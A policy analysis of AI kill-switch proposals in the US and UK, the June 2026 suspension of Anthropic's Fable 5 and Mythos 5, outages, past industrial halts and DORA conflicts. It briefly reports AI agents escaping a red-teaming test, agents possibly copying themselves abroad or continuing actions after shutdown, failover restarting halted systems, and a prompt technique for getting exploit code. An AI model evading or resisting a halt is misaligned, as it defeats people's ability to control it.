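Suppose the Leeds bank's fraud check runs on a covered model and the department stops that model at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The bank falls back on its fixed rules and, if payment volumes are ordinary, its queue passes its limit of 50,000 payments on Wednesday evening. Even if the developer asks for reconsideration within the hour, the department has until Saturday morning to answer. The bank cannot ask for reconsideration itself, because the bill gives that right only to the company that received the order. It could explain its situation to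 the developer, but the developer's interests may differ from the bank's.

The department could fine a company up to $20 million for each day that it defied an emergency order, and up to $2 million a day for other breaches. A company that only just met the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine would be about 15 times that amount. A company earning $7.3 billion a year from its system would lose about as much each day by obeying as by paying the maximum fine. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue.

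Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that it is unclear whether the bill would cover a similar breach. An incident counts only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test. The department could argue that a test stops being structured once the agents escape, and the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill covers only systems that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI had not released the model.

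On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth-highest post a week earlier, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

States can use purchasing contracts to obtain a "kill switch" for AI systems without waiting for Congress. On 23 September, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered officials to develop safeguards for the AI systems that the state buys and to consider a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. A contract with such a switch would protect the state's own services but would not stop the supplier from serving other customers.

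### "Last-resort powers" in the UK

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly reported that eleven MPs supported the proposal. They came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, with one independent.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that a network or information system covered by the regime was compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

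A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm to human life, significant damage to national security, or "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services". The Secretary of State could therefore act before any harm occurs, unlike the American department, which can act only after an incident. But closing a large data centre could itself cause large-scale disruption to essential services. The clause does not require the Secretary of State to compare that disruption with the one the closure is meant to prevent, or to warn the data centre's customers.

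Operators of data centres that train or run AI systems would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a direction and provide a secure channel for receiving one. They would also have had to hold regular emergency exercises to check that they could receive a direction safely and carry it out. These exercises would have tested the operator's ability to stop without requiring customers to take part, so a hospital might not have discovered a weakness in its own fallback until a real order arrived.

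After a shutdown, the data centre could not resume until the operator had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The clause does not let unaffected customers resume service first. If one AI system among hundreds of tenants caused the emergency, a water company in the same building might have to wait until the operator had dealt with that system.

Within seven days of a direction, the Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament a report with the reasons, and then take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House.

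The clause gives operators only a limited right to go to court. If the Secretary of State suspected an operator of breaking the rules on equipment or exercises, officials could close the premises or turn systems off themselves. They would then have to give the operator written notice and tell it that it could apply to the High Court, which could cancel or vary the requirements or order compensation. An operator that obeyed the original direction would get neither the notice nor this route to court, though it could presumably still ask a court to review the decision in the ordinary way. As in the American bill, the operator's customers have no right to bring their own challenge.

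MPs did not add NC12 to the Bill. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a longer version, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). His version adds duties for AI providers as well as data-centre operators, and sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for breaking them. NC12 created an offence but set no penalty.

Clement-Jones's Lords version also deals with unreleased systems. Under NC12, an AI system counts only if it is available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An agent that a company was still testing in a British data centre would not count, however dangerous it became. Under the Lords version, such an agent could count as causing an emergency, but ministers could not order that agent alone to be stopped, because their power over AI systems covers only widely deployed ones. They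 would have to close the data centre, the option most likely to interrupt essential services.

The Lords text also has a drafting error, because Clement-Jones inserted a new subsection on penalties without updating the references to later subsections. Read literally, the duty to give notice applies when someone uses powers under the subsection on prison sentences, which grants no powers. Parliament's drafters could easily fix this, but it matters because the notice and the High Court route are the clause's main safeguards for operators.

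### The government's answer

On 11 September the government rejected the idea. A spokesperson argued that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). Officials were still considering targeted measures, provided they were proportionate.

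A month later the government moved partway towards its critics' position. On 12 October it said it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks to services such as hospitals and utilities, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). On 19 October it tabled its own amendment to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation with industry and detailed regulations would follow.

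Critics disagree about how much this clause does. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and sanction those that refuse. Miller thinks the clause is too weak and treats it mainly as a way to gather information after an incident. Miller recounts that when MPs debated the Bill on 24 November, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he replied that he might have to write to her. Neither critic describes a power to order a shutdown.

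Part 4 of the Bill might give ministers the power to order a shutdown. It lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies, including to a single company for national security purposes. Data-centre operators will be regulated companies, so a minister might try to use Part 4 to close a site. Clement-Jones thinks that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", and an operator would probably argue the same in court if a minister tried.

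On 30 November the government still planned to pass the Bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

| Measure | Trigger | Who must act | Notice and challenge | Protection for essential services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (enacted) | None set | Those who build and oversee high-risk systems | None, because nobody issues an order | The system must halt in a "safe state" |
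| US AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | A listed incident that has already occurred | The company that offers the model | The company notifies its users; it can petition the department and go to a federal court, but must obey meanwhile | The department considers disruption when it writes the rules, but need not when it gives an order |
| UK amendment NC12 (not adopted) | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Data-centre operators | Written notice and a High Court route if officials step in to enforce | None |
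| Lords version of NC12 (opposed by the government) | As NC12, but unreleased systems in data centres also count | Data-centre operators and AI providers | As NC12, with faulty cross-references | None |

### The case for a statutory power

Speaking in support of NC12, Sobel told *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts", and that Britain's lack of preparation was untenable. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the remark. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with Sobel on the amendment and hopes it would put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The amendment describes such systems only in a list of topics for a six-monthly report to Parliament, so the description would not affect when ministers could order a shutdown.

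Clement-Jones proposes something more modest, a democratically accountable way to "halt a runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", to be used only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Moran presents the American bill as compatible with progress in AI. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, he describes stewardship as making sure that "humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

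The best argument for a statute may be that governments will try to stop a dangerous system with or without one, as the American directive in June showed. A statute can at least set a threshold and a right of appeal, and make the government explain itself to the legislature. It could also require the authority to consider essential services, which an improvised order is unlikely to do.

Perez's study of past incidents gives this argument some support. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. In 340 of the 972, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put the means in place. Perez judged that the missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of these and technology in 126.

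These figures need careful interpretation. Two AI models coded the incidents, and they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible only 60 per cent of the time. Perez resolved the disagreements, checked 24 of the incidents on which the models agreed, and corrected five of those. The database also records only harms that became public, and few of its incidents involve agents.

The figures also fit the kill-switch bills less well than the total suggests. For agents and physical harms, the cases that worry the bills' sponsors most, Perez found that the missing element was mostly technical. In those cases, a minister with full legal authority might have had no way to stop the system. The duties in both proposals to build and maintain the ability to stop may therefore matter more than the power to order a halt.

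### The case against

The British government's objection is persuasive against an order to stop a model because Britain, as Smith points out, has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. A British order could cut off British users without stopping the model, whereas an American order to an American developer could stop the service everywhere. The American bill would therefore matter to a bank in Leeds even if Parliament never passed a similar one.

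The objection is weaker against an order to close a site. If an agent in a British data centre were attacking British hospitals, closing the data centre might stop the attack even if the same model were also running in Virginia. Closing it would fail if the agent had copied itself abroad, and ministers might not know whether it had when they gave the order.

Smith's main worry is access to AI models, because companies already delay or withhold some of them in countries with more regulation. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith was writing about the government's October clause, but the risk of a shutdown order could have the same effect. A bank that never received a newer model would then have weaker fraud checks every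 day for the sake of avoiding a rare emergency.

Smith also notes that defenders use these models. In October someone using OpenAI's tools found a security flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. An order to halt a model during a cyber-attack could leave hospitals and banks without a tool for repairing their systems while criminals kept using a different model. The American bill handles this better than the other proposal because the department can suspend particular accounts and leave the rest running.

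Others think the debate misses the larger danger to essential services, which is dependence on foreign technology. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported a British cloud provider's argument that firms also need to reduce that dependence. The provider would gain customers if they did. But a British kill switch would not protect British services from an American one, and Anthropic's customers abroad had already lost access to two models because of an American decision.

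Supporters also disagree about what a kill switch is for. Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, both back one but oppose slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk. Guthrie argued that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop". They see the switch as a safeguard that lets development continue. Sobel, however, planned to follow his amendment with an AI Security Bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", TechRadar reported. A law that forbade certain training runs would interrupt fewer essential services than a shutdown order, because hospitals and banks do not depend on models that have not been trained.

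The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that he would instead use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement allowing people to intervene when AI systems go wrong, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. An agreement would answer his government's objection that a halt in one country leaves the model running in others, but only if the countries that host the models signed it and had their own laws allowing them to act.

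## What have ordered cut-offs and outages shown?

The closest thing so far to a test of a halt order came in June 2026, when a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two working AI models from all customers. Few essential services can have depended on the models yet, so it was a mild test. Cloud outages and older halts in aviation, rail and oil drilling show more about what happens when something people depend on stops. A study of 1,213 AI incidents found that people rarely stop harmful systems.

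### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was then 10:21 p.m. in Leeds and Dublin. NDTV reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, so British customers would have lost the models shortly before midnight. The models were Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public that Tuesday, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

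The government wanted Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. A National Law Review (2026) legal briefing described the directive as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

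The government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this concern to researchers at Amazon, who had prompted the model to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, every one it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Outsiders cannot judge whether the halt was justified, because this is Anthropic's account of its own product and the government has not published its evidence.

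Access returned in stages. According to Kutler and Weldon (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos*, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. These were American organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, subject to conditions he had negotiated with the company, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the episode as lasting two weeks, but 19 days passed between the order and the global return.

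Infrastructure operators regained access before the general public only if they were American. A European grid company with the same need would have had to wait for the controls to end.

Fable 5 had also changed by the time it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A bank that had tested the old version would have had to test the new one before relying on it, so its interruption could have lasted longer than 19 days.

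OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, but this interrupted no services because nobody had built on it yet.

### Who lost a service

The immediate effect was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, according to TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but most of them are unlikely to have come to depend on it in that time. A bank would rarely put a new model into a critical service that quickly. The likelier exception is a firm whose software automatically adopts a supplier's latest model, because it could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone there deciding to. The National Law Review singled out this kind of automatic adoption as a particular risk.

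Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in the security and technology sectors. In NDTV's report, Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, called the withdrawal "an operational shock" for Indian businesses. Neither these reports nor those in TechTarget and the National Law Review name a bank, insurer or other regulated firm whose service failed. This is only weak evidence that no such service failed, because a bank that switched to another model over the weekend would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

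Many banks had no access to Mythos to lose. JPMorgan was among the first partners for Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic announced in April, but British banks had still not arranged access at the end of May, Kutler and Weldon report. Euro zone banks were still excluded in July, according to the Reuters journalist Canepa.

The effect on Japan is less certain. Anthropic had given the Japanese government and several financial institutions access to Mythos at the start of June, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). They received the April model, but the directive named Mythos 5. On 16 June, four days after the directive, a reporter asking the finance minister about the suspension described these institutions as currently able to use the technology, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA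 Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). The institutions may have kept the older model.

The ban most clearly harmed security work. Companies with access to Mythos were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. On 14 June, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director, asking them to lift the ban. They argued that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

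It is hard to say how much the 19 days harmed them. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions could not handle the number of flaws the model was already finding. If repairs were the bottleneck, a pause in finding more flaws would have done less harm than the letter implied. Recovery rules would not cover the harm anyway, because a security test that stops halfway causes no outage and no bank sets a recovery time for it. An attacker might still get in later through a flaw that the test would have found.

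### If a bank had depended on Fable 5

If the directive had come a year later, when the Leeds bank was using Fable 5 to check payments for fraud, the bank's fixed rules would have added 18,000 payments a day to its queue. After 19 ordinary days, 342,000 payments would have been waiting, nearly seven times the bank's limit.

A bank that used Fable 5 through two cloud companies would still have lost access to it, because Anthropic also withdrew the model from the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At the end of June, Anthropic could only promise to restore it there "as quickly as possible".

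A different model would have worked, and Opus 4.8 was available from the same company. Redirecting the software to it might take minutes, but the National Law Review advises firms to check first whether their validation procedures, promises to customers or sector rules require a further review. A bank that had already tested Opus 4.8 for this purpose could have switched over the weekend, while other banks would have had to choose between using an untested model and letting the queue grow.

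The law firm's briefing also covers the risk that automatic failover restarts what an authority has stopped. It advises companies to look for software that calls the suspended models, including through fallback settings, and to ask whether a supplier could keep sending requests to those models unless the customer prevents it. This risk was small in June because Anthropic had switched the models off at the source. It would be larger with a model that several companies host independently, because a customer's fallback setting could reach a copy that was still running.

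### Fear of a foreign off switch

Companies normally know in advance what export controls bar them from selling or using, and they plan around the limits. Hamilton Mann of the Artificial Integrity Institute told TechTarget that the June directive was different because it withdrew something firms might already have built into their work. He compared it to a cloud provider shutting down a service.

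Banks outside the United States reacted by looking for more suppliers, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. They feared another government decision could cut off their access, though rising prices were also a reason. Some European regulators reportedly raised concerns in private about how much the banks depend on a few companies.

This fear extends beyond AI models to cloud services in general. Kelly reports that 74 per cent of respondents to a Proton survey worried about losing access to services, and that some ranked this above ransomware. Proton sells European alternatives to American email and storage, so it benefits from this worry. The survey did not measure how often such cut-offs happen.

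Executives interviewed by NDTV suggested several protections. Tandon wanted companies to use more than one supplier and seek protection in their contracts. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the software company AppSquadz, recommended software that lets a firm switch between AI providers. Amit Relan of mFilterIt thought firms should reconsider sovereign cloud, which is computing under domestic control. These measures would all help protect a firm from an arbitrary foreign order, but they would affect a justified order in different ways.

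A second supplier does not obstruct a halt, because the firm can obey an order against either supplier and switch to the other.

A cloud company might promise its European customers that it will challenge any foreign order to cut them off. The challenge would not delay the halt if the company had to obey while waiting for a ruling, as it would under the American AI Kill Switch Act. It would cause a delay only if a court suspended the order or the company refused to comply until a court had ruled. Ninety minutes leaves little time for a court to suspend the order, and a company that refused to comply would be breaking the law of its home country. A promise of immediate notice would probably be more useful to customers than a promise to sue, and it would not slow the halt.

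Sovereign cloud could be the biggest obstacle to a halt. Suppose an American company builds a cloud in Germany with local staff and copies of all the software it needs, so that it can keep running if the company cuts it off. That independence could let German hospitals carry on if Washington ordered the company to close the cloud during a trade dispute, but it could also let an AI agent in the cloud keep attacking American hospitals after Washington ordered the closure to stop it.

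In the second case only a German or EU authority could stop the agent, and it would need both the legal power to act and evidence that may be in American hands. A country that wants to be independent of foreign off switches therefore has a greater need for its own power to order a halt.

### What ordinary outages add

For customers, a cloud outage begins the same way as an ordered halt to cloud services. The Google Cloud and Microsoft outages of late 2026 came well over a year and a half after DORA began to apply.

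These outages show that the rules had not removed the dependence on a few suppliers, but they are a poor test of whether redundancy works. A firm might have lost its service because it had no backup, because the backup ran with the same cloud company, or because the switch to it failed. Firms whose backups took over without trouble do not appear in news reports. The British banks' figures have the same weakness, since a list of 158 failures presumably leaves out faults that a backup prevented from affecting customers.

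The Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours, twice the Leeds bank's 12-hour limit for payments. A bank with that limit would have exceeded it if its payments had relied on Microsoft with no alternative.

During an outage, the supplier's engineers try to restore the service and everyone wants them to succeed, but a service halted by order may be working perfectly and returns only when an authority is satisfied.

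| Interruption | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure at nine British banks and building societies, 2023 to 2025 | About 5 hours | The firm restored its service |
| Microsoft outage, November 2026 | 24 hours | The supplier restored its service |
| Mythos 5, for selected American organisations | 14 days | The Commerce Secretary approved access |
| Fable 5, worldwide | 19 days | Anthropic added a safeguard and the government lifted its controls |
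| Boeing 737 MAX in the United States, 2019 to 2020 | 20 months | The regulator approved a redesign |

Five cases are far too few to support a general rule, but the outages and the orders differ widely. A firm that tests its fallback for a day has prepared only for the cases in the first two rows of the table.

### Halts in aviation, rail and oil drilling

Perez describes how American regulators grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, two days after China and a day after the European regulator. They acted before anyone had established the cause of the second crash. The order took effect at once, but it provided for a safe stop by letting aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". The British proposal to shut down data centres has no comparable provision, although a hospital in the middle of transferring patient records would need one.

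The regulators set no date for the aircraft's return. Before it could carry passengers again, Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and the regulator had to review the result. When regulators grounded the Boeing 787 over battery fires in 2013, airlines likewise had to modify the battery by an approved method before flying the plane again. Each order covered one type of aircraft, so an airline could keep flying its other types.

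California's regulators and the federal road-safety agency have used gentler measures for cars. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles over its Autosteer feature through a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. An update like this avoids the conflict with continuity if it is safe to wait while engineers write it.

Shutting down a machine can also disable what keeps it safe. On 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the air brakes were helping to hold the train. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town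 and exploded, killing 47 people.

The train appeared to have two kinds of brake, but one needed a running engine and the other was too weak to hold the train alone. Some computing fallbacks can fail in the same way because they depend on the system being shut down. If a water company's manual controls take their readings from an AI system that an authority has just shut down, staff will discover the problem when they try to use the controls. The Canadian government responded to the disaster with rules for securing a train after it has stopped.

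A 2013 incident at Holland Park station on the London Underground showed what people do when they trigger a stop mechanism and get no response. Smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. A cloud customer who is told nothing after a shutdown is in less danger, but will also act without information, for instance by moving a halted workload to another region.

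An order that covers too much can fail in court and still do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium" because the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced it with another order to the same effect, and an appeals court later held that the judge's ruling applied only to the original.

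The drilling companies' victory did not bring the work back. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drillers later went bankrupt. A 2018 law-journal article by Amanda Hale, which Perez cites, put the losses at roughly 60,000 jobs and found that deepwater permits had fallen by about 71 per cent. The spill alone would have caused some of this. Still, if a government closed every data centre running a certain kind of model after an incident at one of them, it could expect the same objection, and some of the business might move abroad permanently.

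### How often people stop harmful AI systems

These cases are well known because someone ordered a stop, but Perez's incident study also counts the times when nobody did. It uses the AI Incident Database, the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez took the records as of May 2026, which covered 1,480 incidents since 2003, and set 80 of them aside to develop the study's questions.

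Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded the remaining 1,400 incidents. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether somebody could have stopped it. Where a stop would have been possible but the means did not exist, they recorded whether technology or legal authority was missing. Perez set the rules for settling their disagreements before he applied them to the full set. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

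The system was stopped in 241 of these incidents, about a fifth. Government agencies and courts ordered the stop in 99. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began producing racist posts. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34, and an automatic cut-off inside the system worked in only 32.

The 34 cut-offs at the infrastructure layer are the most relevant to orders against data centres and cloud companies, but they involve platforms as well as cloud providers, so 34 is not a count of closed data centres. In one of these incidents, the provider acted although no law could have forced it to. Perez's questions did not cover which other services the cut-offs interrupted, so the study cannot show how they affected anyone else.

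Perez also sorted the incidents by how independently the system acted. In his study, an agentic system, such as a driverless car, pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. An assistive system helps a person decide. The table combines Perez's counts with figures calculated from his percentages.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Someone could have stopped it but did not | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
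|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Perez's examples of missing authority include COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Its inaccuracy and racial skew were well documented, but no one had created a body with the power to suspend it.

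For agentic systems the pattern reverses, with technology missing in 30 incidents and authority in 5. These figures do not make a strong case for engineering over legislation, because only 6 of the 30 incidents involved software agents like those that worry legislators. The rest involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots and 1 other kind of system. The vehicles often lacked something like a camera that could tell a white lorry from a bright sky, and closing a data centre would not have supplied it.

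Of the 82 agentic systems in the table that nobody stopped, 47 already had a working means of stopping them, and someone with access to it did not act. A new switch or statute would not obviously have changed that, but better information about what the system was doing, or a clearer duty to act, might have.

Perez acknowledges how much these figures depend on judgement. The two models' agreement on whether a stop had been feasible, corrected for chance, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Perez has no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology. The classification by independence, which the reversal depends on, is the least reliable of the descriptive labels.

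One coding rule also raised the count of cases attributed to missing authority. Perez included deepfakes and similar content that spreads through online platforms, on the ground that victims mainly lack a legal remedy that works across borders. But he also recorded that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance, and a reader who gave that more weight would move many incidents into the technology category. Harms from false or misleading information make up 236 of the 506 cases of missing authority, so the total depends heavily on this choice. Perez reports that the main findings hold when he uses only the incidents on which both models agreed.

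The catalogue is likely to miss cases where a company quietly switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone, so the true share of systems that people stop is probably higher than a fifth. Perez's copy dates from May 2026, so it omits the June directive and the July attack on Hugging Face. Only two of its 1,213 incidents involve a system that resisted a stop. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco, and in the other, the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political subject after its operators first tried to correct it.

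## Which duty prevails when a halt order arrives?

A valid halt order from a firm's own government would usually prevail over the firm's duty to keep a service running. The two seldom conflict, because the firm has to restore the service, which it can often do without the halted computing. Harder cases arise when the order comes from another country or goes to somebody else, such as the firm's cloud company. No court or regulator appears to have decided such a case, so lawyers would have to infer the answers from the texts of the laws and general legal principles.

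### When a government orders the firm itself to stop

Suppose an Irish law let a minister stop a dangerous AI system, and the minister ordered the Dublin payment company to switch off its fraud model at every site. Lawyers traditionally use three rules to choose between conflicting laws. A higher-ranking law prevails over a lower one, a later law over an earlier one, and a specific law over a general one.

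DORA is an EU regulation, which outranks a national statute, so the Irish law could not override it merely by being newer. The rule that a later law prevails over an earlier one applies only between laws of the same rank. That rule could matter if the order rested on another EU regulation, such as the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, after DORA.

The rule that a more specific law prevails over a general one, known as *lex specialis*, gives no clear answer. The European Union's DORA is more specific about payment companies, and the Irish law would be more specific about dangerous AI. DORA's preamble calls it *lex specialis*, but only in relation to NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity rules. Financial firms therefore follow DORA where the two overlap, but a bank could not rely on that label to claim priority over a halt order.

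Judges need these rules only when they cannot reconcile the two laws, and here they usually could. DORA requires the company to have spare capacity, plans and tests, but not to run this particular model. The EU's delegated regulation under DORA also requires recovery plans to consider alternatives where the main measures may not be feasible because of "costs, risks, logistics, or unforeseen circumstances". A company that falls back on fixed rules because it cannot lawfully start its Frankfurt copy would be doing what DORA requires.

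### What DORA reserves to national governments

If the company had scrapped its fixed rules, obeying the minister would mean stopping payments. Its best defence would then be Article 1(3) of DORA, which leaves intact the member states' responsibility for "essential State functions concerning public security, defence and national security". If criminals were using the fraud model to break into hospitals, an order to stop it would probably fall within public security. DORA's higher rank would then give the company no reason to disobey, because DORA allows for such an order.

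The clause does not exempt the company from the rest of DORA, so the company would still have to tell its clients about a major outage and look for another way to process payments. It would probably also have to report the outage to its supervisor, since DORA's definition of an incident covers events that the firm did not plan and that harm the availability of its services. The preamble's only example of the clause is a state withholding information that would harm its security if released, which is very different from a state shutting down a payment system.

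A government could not prevent a legal challenge to an order by calling it a matter of national security. The clause applies "in accordance with Union law", and the preamble preserves review by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. An order that shut down a French model to help an Irish competitor would probably fail if challenged. The clause covers only member states, so it would not protect an order from the US government.

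Britain has no equivalent conflict between EU and national law. The FCA and PRA make their rules under powers that Parliament gave them, so a halt order authorised by statute would almost certainly prevail over those rules. The FCA's guidance supports this conclusion, since it advises firms not to break another regulatory obligation to meet an impact tolerance.

The UK Parliament may settle this question expressly for data-centre operators. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, has a clause headed "Compliance with directions under section 43 to take priority". Section 43 contains the power to give directions for national security. The heading suggests that an operator could not refuse a direction to close by citing its duty to manage disruptions. The Bill does not regulate banking, so the clause would probably not help the Leeds bank, which would have to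 rely on the general principle and the FCA's guidance.

### Why a supervisor would rarely punish obedience

DORA requires member states to give supervisors the power to penalise breaches, but it does not require a penalty for every breach. A supervisor imposing a penalty must weigh how well the firm cooperated and how far it was to blame, so a firm that stopped on a minister's order would help its case by telling its supervisor at once. It could also use its records as evidence, because Article 11 requires firms to record what they did before and during a disruption. If the supervisor fined it anyway, the supervisor would have to give proper reasons, and the firm could appeal. A firm that had never arranged a fallback would have a much weaker appeal.

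Supervisors can also promise in advance not to enforce a rule, which lawyers call forbearance. A promise from the Irish supervisor would reassure the Dublin company, but it would not stop shops from suing for lost sales. It also might not bind the supervisor of a bank affected by the same order, because the European Central Bank supervises the largest euro-area banks, while national authorities supervise payment companies. DORA requires these supervisors to cooperate with one another, but not with the minister or agency that issues a halt order, unless that agency is also the country's cybersecurity authority.

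British ministers might be able to arrange some forbearance themselves. The Bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to the regulators that enforce it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026), a record of the committee debate of 10 February. If the power is wide enough, a minister who closed a data centre could tell Ofcom not to penalise the operator for the outage. The power would not extend to the FCA or the PRA, which do not enforce the Bill. The rejected shutdown amendment, NC12, would only have required public authorities to take account of ministerial guidance on using their powers to help operators comply, according to the text on the UK Parliament website. The guidance might have covered financial regulators, although the clause names only licensing and planning authorities.

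A halt order would create the least conflict between duties if it came from the financial supervisor. Under Article 50 of DORA, supervisors can make a firm stop any practice that breaches the regulation, temporarily or permanently. If the fraud model had become a security risk to the company's own systems, the Irish supervisor could order the company to stop using it and would then judge the resulting outage itself.

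### When only the cloud company receives the order

Suppose the minister instead orders the cloud company to close its Dublin region. The order does not bind the payment company, which must still resume its activities under DORA, and failover soon restarts the fraud model in Frankfurt. The halt has failed even though both companies have complied with their duties.

Queued tasks may also continue after a site closes, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, and an AI agent may have started processes in other firms' systems. If the agent had already instructed a bank to send 200 transfers at noon, closing the agent's region at 10.30 would not cancel them.

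The payment company would probably breach DORA's rule against unsafe backups if it started a second copy of the fraud model knowing that criminals had taken the model over. If it knew only that the Dublin region was down, it would have no reason not to start one. Whether the halt succeeds may therefore depend on what the cloud company tells its customers about the closure.

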